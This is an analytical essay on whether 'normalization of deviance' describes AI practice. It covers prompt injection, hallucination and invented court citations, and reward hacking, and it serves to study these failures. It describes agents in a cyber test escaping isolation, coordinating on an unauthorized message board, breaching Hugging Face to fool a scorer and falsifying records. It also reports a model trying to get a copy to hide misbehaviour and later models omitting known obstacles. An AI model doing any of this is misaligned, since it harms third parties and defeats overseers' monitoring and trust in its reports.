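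William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, repeated the charge to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said that OpenAI had pioneered some of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He also said that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers at the company bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Two months earlier he had said on a podcast that he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI", as Futurism reported. The testimony is more useful than the Titanic comparison because security logs and repair records could confirm or refute it.

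Saunders also thought it plausible that someone could build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most jobs, in as little as three years, or by September 2027. He said only that this was plausible, so he would not be wrong if the date passed without it. He also saw a "real risk" that OpenAI would miss important dangerous capabilities in future systems. The incidents of 2026 can help to test that, provided one separates capabilities that testers missed from those they found and the company accepted, since only the second kind could be normalization.

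Staff who left later put more weight on competition. In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had led safety work on OpenAI's product launches, described a "really bad equilibrium". He said in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that even if a laboratory wants to be responsible, its rivals can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race".

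Coxon's description of Anthropic counts somewhat against normalization there. People who build a technology they still think could be disastrous, because a rival will otherwise get there first, have not come to see the risk as acceptable, as the shuttle engineers did. Their reasoning is closer to the deliberate calculation that Vaughan rejected as an explanation for Challenger. All this testimony also comes from people who disagreed strongly enough to leave, and colleagues who had got used to a lower standard would have had no reason to resign over it.

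### From Challenger to prompt injection

Early in 2024, a former spacecraft test engineer who had moved to writing AI risk management standards published *Reflections on safety* on the OECD's AI policy site. The essay relies on Feynman's appendix and does not mention Vaughan. It compares the race to train larger models to NASA's launch schedule, and compares models that behave unexpectedly to O-rings that eroded when they should not have. The engineer argued that safety inevitably comes second if developers scale up first and evaluate the risks afterwards.

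The schedule comparison is the better of the two. Feynman observed that when officials must keep to a timetable, they alter the safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". That describes normalization well, and anyone can look for it by comparing successive versions of a developer's rules. The engineer did not identify a laboratory that had done this. The O-ring comparison is weaker because NASA knew what the rings were supposed to do, while nobody had a comparable specification for a general-purpose model. Surprising behaviour therefore shows that developers don't fully understand their product, but not that they have come to accept worse behaviour than they originally expected.

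*Reflections on safety* offers SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight, as a model of good practice. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since the programme began in 1963. The USS Scorpion, lost in 1968, had not been certified because of schedule pressure. The essay criticizes NASA for treating a clean record as proof of safety, and the same caution applies to SUBSAFE, although six decades of a whole fleet at sea are much better evidence than 24 shuttle flights. The programme's "questioning attitude" and independent checks are better reasons to copy it than its record alone.

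Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI products directly. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* appeared on his own site, Embrace the Red, on 4 December 2025. He is a professional attacker of computer systems: the Chaos Computer Club lists him as Red Team Director at the games company Electronic Arts, and he built similar teams at Microsoft and Uber. His argument has four steps:

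1. *Model output is untrusted.* A language model doesn't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker can feed it text, as in prompt injection.
2. *Vendors have reason to know this.* Current understanding of the models contradicts the assumption that their output is reliable.
3. *Products act on the output anyway.* More and more systems let a model take actions with real consequences.
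4. *Quiet periods look like safety.* Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

The first three steps describe a known flaw in a product that people use anyway. A company could accept that risk for good reasons and limit what the model may do, or it could recklessly endanger its customers' data. Only the fourth step makes this an argument about normalization. Security engineers have long had a rule against acting on untrusted input, which is a plausible prior standard. To show that a particular vendor had normalized departures from it, one would need evidence that the vendor once required a person to approve some action and later removed the requirement because no attack had succeeded. Release notes might show the requirement and its removal, but establishing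 the reason would probably take internal documents.

Rehberger's inference is sound. Suppose an agent, a model that takes actions with tools, has handled 10,000 emails without harm. By the arithmetic used for the shuttle, the rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.03% per email, at 95% confidence. But this assumes that the next email resembles the earlier ones. If none of the 10,000 contained an attack, the record doesn't show how the agent would respond to one. Attacks also differ from the cold weather at the shuttle launch site, which did not depend on what anyone knew about O-rings, because an attacker can study an agent and write the email most likely to fool it.

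Six days later Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, published *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a blog post named after Rehberger's essay. He said the essay addressed a worry he had held for some time, and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of economic harm. He summarized Vaughan's concept as organizations "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards" and getting away with it. This is looser than her version, because knowingly ignoring a safety protocol may simply be misconduct.

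Nobody in either group connected Horizon with Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance. Tennison, McQuillan, the Public Law Project and Howl did not use the concept, and neither *Reflections on safety* nor Willison mentioned Horizon. Tennison and Rehberger both objected to treating fallible output as reliable, but their arguments otherwise differ. Tennison was concerned with people who cannot see or challenge the evidence an institution uses to accuse them. Her warning would be just as valid if the institution had trusted its computer completely from the first day. Rehberger's warning depends on trust growing with each uneventful use, so it needs evidence that trust increased over time.

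Willison's question suggests getting such evidence by watching how vendors respond to a serious attack that makes the news. If they restored human approval or cut back what their agents could do, the earlier lack of visible harm would look like the reason they had relaxed their safeguards. If they changed nothing, commercial pressure would be the more likely explanation.

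## Why hallucination persists and how developers and users live with it

McQuillan called AI's errors "foundational". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI staff, supports him on the first stage of a model's training but not on the second. It argues that the first stage makes some false statements almost unavoidable. In the second, it says, developers could train a model to admit that it doesn't know, but the industry ranks models with tests that reward guessing. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

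### Facts without a pattern

In May 2025 the researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

Developers begin by fitting a model to an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns to assign high probability to the kind of text that people write. Spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, so models rarely misspell words. But a person's name doesn't predict their birthday. A model will usually reproduce Einstein's birthday because it appears many times in the training text. For an obscure person, the model has learned only the general form of a birthday, which 365 dates fit.

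Kalai and colleagues turn this into a proof by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and sorting statements into valid and false. They use the model itself as the sorter: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A falsehood that passes is therefore also one that the model will produce fairly often. It follows that a model which sorts badly must generate errors too, at a rate of at least

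2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false answers) − *δ*

The term *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. A question about a birthday has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, at least about 19.5% of the birthday statements it produces will be false.

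A simpler rule for facts like these is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how likely the next one is to be new.

Some falsehoods have other causes. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in steps, spelled the word out and found one. Better models can remove that kind of error, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was missing from the training text.

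The proof covers less than it may seem to. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text contains many, which should make hallucination worse. The proof also grew out of a 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework has no semantic notion of truth. It defines a fact as whatever belongs to the body of text the model learns from, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper separates valid from false statements directly, but it still takes that division as given.

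More importantly, the proof applies to a model straight out of pretraining, and customers use models that developers have trained further. Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but few people would pay for it. Other theorists they cite have shown that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid outputs or be unable to produce some valid ones. Developers can therefore reduce falsehoods by letting a model refuse more often, but they have to decide how many refusals their customers will tolerate.

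### Why guessing pays

In the second stage, post-training, developers try to turn a text predictor into a reliable assistant. They compare the results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. A guess that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.6 points on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than "I don't know" earns.

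Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some target *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's confidence is *c*, a guess is then worth

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This comes to zero when *c* equals *t*, so answering pays only above the target. At 60% confidence the sums are:

| Target *t* | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average value of a guess |
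|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual scoring) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise the expected score whenever confidence was above about 67%.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under the usual scoring, the guessing model wins 70 to 60, despite giving 30 false answers. With a target of 0.75, each false answer loses 3 points, so the guessing model scores −20 and the abstaining model still scores 60.

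Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repair. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale of 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows what this scoring hides. According to Live in the Future, it scored 57% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. That was the highest accuracy yet, but its hallucination rate on the same test was nearly nine in ten. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 57 correctly and almost 39 wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy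 treats wrong answers and declined questions the same.

The researchers argue that special tests for hallucination won't change much while the main rankings still reward guessing. They want the mainstream benchmarks to state a confidence target in their instructions. Some exams for people have long deducted marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

This diagnosis is convenient for OpenAI because it spreads the blame across the industry's leaderboards. Developers don't have to use the same scoring when they train their own models. But a cautious model does look worse than a rival's confident one, which creates the kind of production pressure Vaughan would recognize. That pressure can affect even people who take the flaw seriously. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls hallucination "a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

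### What developers measure

The published rates come from very different tests. In 2025 OpenAI ran its models on thousands of prompts that imitated real ChatGPT conversations and had another AI model with web access check the answers. AIgazine reported that 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses had at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* gives lower figures from August 2025, with GPT-5 under 1.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 4.2%. Those come from a test by the company Vectara in which a model must summarize a news article without adding anything to it, so it doesn't have to remember any facts.

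OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on harder material. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautions that the results are not error rates for ordinary use, which should be much lower.

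Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on OpenAI's internal tests. Artificial Analysis found 51% and 92% in independent tests. The gap between 4.2% and 51% is less alarming than it looks if Artificial Analysis again excluded every question the model got right.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noticed that OpenAI had changed Astra's published rate from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch and then changed it back. They blamed "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test with small adjustments to get the best score. A clerical error could also explain the changes, but either way, a customer who checked between them would have seen about half the rate OpenAI now publishes.

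Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a more cautious model. On a set of factual questions in several languages, it answered 12.1% incorrectly and said it was unsure on 55.2%, leaving only about a third answered correctly, according to the charts from Anthropic's system card in hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The model also rejected false premises in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made this test harder, so neither figure is comparable with those in its earlier cards.

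Among models that took the same test, the hallucination rate fell sharply from Sol to Astra. It had not been falling steadily before that. GPT-5.5 and Sol both had rates of around nine in ten on what appears to be the same external test, and OpenAI's internal figure rose once in 2025. Such a large drop between two models suggests that a developer can reduce hallucination considerably without waiting for the industry to change its benchmarks.

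A model that makes fewer factual errors won't necessarily report candidly on its own work. In OpenAI's tests, the later models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on a task, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Invented cases in court

The software researcher Derek Jones (2025) wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, that people have learned to treat computer output as accurate, and that people went to jail in the Horizon affair because of that belief. He was replying to a correspondent who thought that anyone could catch hallucinations by putting the same question to three AI systems. Jones doubted that people who use AI to save time would bother.

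The best public record of what happens when people don't check AI output comes from court cases, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that lawyers cite. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases* of court decisions about material that AI invented. Its entry for Mata v. Avianca, decided in New York in June 2023, lists ten pieces of case law fabricated by ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled having "naively assumed" that the publicity around the first such scandal would deter other lawyers.

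The database held 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 712 at the end of December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,870 by 11 August 2026 (Sugar, 2026, in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*) and 2,184 by 10 October (Vaquill, 2026). It therefore grew by fewer than three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day in 2026, with no further increase in pace between August and October.

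That is growth in recorded cases, which may differ from growth in bad filings. Volunteers contribute entries to the database, so it will catch more cases as it becomes better known. The database also depends on written rulings. The analyst at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned in open court about hallucinations in his brief, because no written opinion had followed. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without any trouble.

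Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which found that 60% of the US cases in the database involved people representing themselves. Of 3,609 errors, 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. Specialist legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

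Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes one of the harshest rulings so far, in the New York trademark case Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue. In June 2025 the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. When Judge Failla ordered him to explain, he filed a response that appeared to be AI-generated and contained another false citation. The judge warned him that new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases, but he then filed a third document with another invented case.

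He said under oath that he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against his client after finding that the lawyer had acted in bad faith. In October the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

He had checked the cases, but with the same kind of tool that invented them. Similarly, after a Louisiana lawyer's clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft, the lawyer asked Anthropic's Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or distorted quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Sugar describes a Connecticut litigant without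 a lawyer who consulted four AI platforms and still filed four invented citations.

Repeated AI review helps less when the reviewers make the same mistakes. If each of three reviews misses 30% of invented cases, all three together will miss less than 3% if their failures are independent, but 30% if they all miss the same cases. Models trained on similar text probably miss many of the same cases, though court records can't confirm this because they contain only the reviews that failed.

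In some firms, no one took responsibility for checking AI output. In December 2025 an Illinois court sanctioned a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 over false citations and quotations in a brief. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* recounts that the partner had used ChatGPT and knew other partners would review her draft. They did, but lead counsel told the court he had not considered checking the cases part of his final review. Another court had previously sanctioned the same partner for a motion with at least 12 invalid citations.

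### Was there a standard to depart from?

One can object that no standard has slipped here, because nobody promised a chatbot that makes no errors. For developers, this objection is largely right. The section on hallucinations in Astra's system card sets no rate above which OpenAI would hold a model back. OpenAI knows about the flaw, since it measures it for each new model, but its researchers explain the flaw's persistence by the rewards for guessing rather than by a run of uneventful years. The level of error that OpenAI tolerates has also gone down lately. GPT-5.1 was released with a higher rate than GPT-5, but this would count as a departure only if OpenAI had a rule that each model must be at least as accurate as the last.

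OpenAI's practice resembles risk acceptance in some ways. The company records the flaw, explains it and tracks it, but its system card gives no limit like the one NASA had for O-ring erosion, and developers keep changing the tests. A harder test is usually an improvement, but each change also interrupts the series of comparable results that might have shown an outsider that a standard was slipping.

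The objection fails for lawyers, who had a duty to verify what they cite before ChatGPT existed. An amendment to one US state's court rules now makes that duty explicit, requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library notes. A lawyer who relies on a machine has to answer for its output, whereas Castleton had to disprove the output of a machine that the Post Office relied on.

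Courts have also refused to accept the departures. Sugar counts 797 court orders on the use of AI in filings, and seven courts that punished someone for AI fabrications in the first six days of August 2026. The Louisiana judge, Jerry Edwards Jr., wrote that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse." Punishments are still uneven, and Legal Reader warns that some people may gamble on getting only a warning. A lawyer who did so would be making the kind of deliberate calculation that Vaughan set out to find at NASA but did not find.

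Individual lawyers may still have let their own standards slip. In April 2026, a New York magistrate judge ordered the lawyer Tricia Lindsay to pay $2,500. Lindsay had described a routine of manually checking every citation against legal databases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge called the suggestion that she had done so in this case obviously false, because any such check would have exposed the inventions at once. Her answer shows that she knew the standard, but not whether she had gradually stopped meeting it or had never met it.

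The Illinois firm comes closest to a documented loosening of standards. It had once required its IT department and its leadership to approve any use of AI in a brief. By the time of the false citations, it required only that lawyers "meticulously review" what the AI produced. The change may have been sensible, since an IT department's approval does not verify citations. We could call it normalization only if we knew that the firm dropped the approval rule because nothing had gone wrong under it.

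Several of the firm's lawyers, including the partner who used ChatGPT, had published articles about the danger of relying on AI without verification. Unlike NASA's engineers, who came to believe that they understood the joint, these lawyers had not come to believe that the output was safe. If use of AI generally rises while trust in it falls, many other people will also be using a tool that they don't trust. Deadlines would explain this better than a record without failures does, and Charlotin's data suggest that time pressure is part of the problem.

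The third of the four questions is the hardest to answer from court records, because the lawyers most likely to file unchecked work again are those who got away with it, and they are not in the database. One-time surveys about whether people check AI output have a similar weakness, because people who never checked and people who stopped will give the same answer. Only a study that followed the same people for months and recorded what they verified could show whether a run of good answers makes them careless.

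There is some reason to expect that users check a tool's answers less often when they rarely find errors, and that better models will make this problem worse. If 17% of a tool's answers are wrong, a lawyer who checks ten of them has about a 16% chance of finding no errors. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is 82%, and checking starts to look like a waste of time. If a check always catches an error, and lawyers check 95% of the less accurate tool's answers but only half of the more accurate tool's, unchecked errors would make up 0.85% of the less accurate tool's answers and 1% of the more accurate tool's.

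## Reward hacking in training, in tests and on real systems

A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages a model to guess, though the guess may be right. In reward hacking, a model exploits a similar weakness in automatic scoring and can earn full marks for work it has not done.

### How training rewards the wrong thing

Suppose an AI developer trains a model by having it repair a shop's program, which should take 10% off every order but gets the sums wrong. An automatic grader runs the repaired program on orders of £20, £50 and £100, and awards a point if it returns £18, £45 and £90. The model can earn the point by correcting the formula, or by leaving the formula alone and adding three lines that return the expected answers for those three orders. With those lines, the program passes every test, but a customer who spends £30 still pays the wrong price.

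The designers wanted a working program, but the grader checks only three results, so it gives both repairs the same score. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses such scores, makes whatever earned the point more likely next time. In a simplified version, each round of training multiplies the odds of hacking by the hack's success rate divided by the honest repair's. If hacks pass 90% of the time and honest repairs 30%, the odds triple each round. A model that at first hacked in 1% of its attempts would hack in about 71% after five rounds. If a task has no honest solution, every attempt that earns a point is a hack.

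In August 2026, OpenAI published two examples from its own training. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its results with those of a hidden original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In the other, an agent had to change the time shown on a social media post through an interface that didn't allow this. It took control of the machine and changed the time from there. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks like this one but can't catch them all at the scale of its training.

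It isn't always clear what counts as a hack. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and an employer would often be pleased if a programmer did the same. These lookups count as cheating because the designers didn't intend them, but the grader doesn't record what the designers intended. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed. But when it re-examined old training runs in the summer of 2026, it found hacks it had not known about, and cheating had become more common as those runs went on.

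### Three estimates for one model

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, encountered reward hacking when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

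METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon therefore depended on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
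|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Scoring a cheating run as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether Sol could have done the task honestly. Discarding the runs avoids that assumption but left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Even the lowest estimate may be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as an honest success.

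In this way, a tolerated flaw can corrupt the measure people use to judge safety. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would need them under two of the three estimates, but not under the one METR normally uses. Reward hacking changes the score itself, whereas O-ring erosion at NASA did not affect the instruments engineers used to measure it.

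METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it. If Sol had also cheated on the other benchmarks, those scores would have the same weakness.

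METR also found Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it was overt and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also catch worse behaviour, such as systematic power-seeking. It partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training against a model's chain of thought, the working text that the model writes before it acts. Penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in that text could teach it to leave them out.

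A future model that cheated less would not necessarily be safer. METR said it might become more concerned if bad behaviour largely disappeared, because the model could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already told METR of cases in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

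### When cheating spreads

On 21 November 2025 Anthropic published research suggesting that reward hacking can affect much more than test scores. According to CyberScoop, the study had 21 contributors, including some from Redwood Research, an AI safety and security nonprofit. They gave a newly pretrained model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to develop Claude. The model learned to pass tests without solving the problems.

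When the model learned to cheat, its scores rose sharply on every test of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers want. The Decoder reports that the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary bad actors and pretended to follow safety rules. The researchers had not trained it to deceive anyone. In the headline of *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, IBTimes UK claims that the AI hid dangerous intent 70% of the time. That figure does not apply to the Claude that customers use, because the researchers had deliberately told this model how to cheat. They showed that hacking can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

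*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misalignment rose when reward hacking began and did not rise in training runs where the model never learned to hack. Some other difference between the runs could still explain this result.

Stronger evidence comes from changing what the model is told about the hack. Anthropic researchers found that strict instructions not to hack made sabotage and lying more likely once the model hacked anyway. Telling the model during training that the hack was permitted reduced the spread from hacking to other misbehaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with this kind of permission had misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Possibly, a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to break rules in general, whereas a model with permission learns only a trick for one kind of task.

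Such a prompt resembles normalization because the developer, unable to stop a forbidden behaviour, declares it acceptable. But Vaughan's concept is about what people in an organization come to believe, and researchers who write such a prompt still regard the hack as a fault. They have a specific harm in mind and can compare the result with a training run that lacks the prompt, whereas NASA's managers had no such comparison when they reclassified O-ring erosion.

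*Shallow Beliefs* also tested something closer to normalization by training a model on artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view, maintained it in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably, but the training did not protect it against wider misalignment. A general belief that hacking is fine therefore seems to give less protection than permission to hack in a specific task.

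Permission to hack is better described as a treatment than as normalization, but it treats only the misalignment that hacking can cause. The model still hacks, and the shop's customer still pays the wrong price. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misalignment until something in the context triggers it, so a model might pass its safety tests and misbehave later. Permission would become normalization if a developer stopped repairing its graders because the hacks it permitted no longer seemed to do harm.

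### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company while taking a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on isolated environments to keep the agents apart and off the internet.

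Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had attempted 198 of them many times without solving any. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that could not find an honest solution looked around their environment for another way to pass. Some found that they could exchange messages through a shared internal service, and they also reached the internet.

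In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this unauthorized message board. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on Sol. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

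OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) reported similarly in late July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. But Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood Research, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but their messages and chains of thought show that they expected a second check on how they had obtained it.

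The agents broke into another company's systems to get past a check that OpenAI had never switched on. They could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The two accounts of the motive overlap. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifying agents found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect these classifications closely. The classifying agents ran on Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

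The remedy depends on the motive. Keeping answers out of reach would solve much of the problem if the agents had cheated mostly to get answers. If they cheated mostly to fool the scorer, a stricter scorer might prompt more elaborate cheating. Some of that happened here. The agents looked for ways to falsify their records because they expected them to be checked, and about 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained false entries, all of which were small tests.

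The agents' instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This sounds like a person in an organization where everyone has stopped following a rule, but the agent still recognized the rule and gave reasons for breaking it, which is closer to the amoral calculator than to Vaughan's engineers. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

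### What OpenAI had seen before July

The attack grew out of behaviour that had appeared in training two months earlier. In May, agents whose tasks depended on missing or blocked files began leaving requests for one another on the shared service. By 26 May some had used the service to get onto the internet, and around that time an internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

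On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. METR's evaluation of Sol, dated the same day, lists OpenAI's extensive monitoring of "internal deployments" as a good sign. That monitoring had caught real incidents, but OpenAI has since acknowledged that its checks on chains of thought had focused more on the models its staff used for coding than on research runs like the ExploitGym one. METR's argument that OpenAI would notice something worse was therefore weaker for research runs.

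A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Responders discovered how much control the agents had gained only after the agents' activity overloaded the service on 4 July. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and told the company that makes the software. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents had a new message board by the next day.

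The approval of these repairs is a good example of structural secrecy. The leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance when they approved the repairs, although more junior staff had identified the board more than a week earlier.

OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Almost everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators had permission to look back only to 26 June, and nearly all the records they saw were from 7 July or later.

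### Reports from users

Reward hacking in a laboratory matters to customers if similar behaviour appears in products. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected posts on X in which people described AI systems deceiving them or disobeying instructions. Common Dreams reported that the centre identified nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and that the rate rose almost fivefold over that period.

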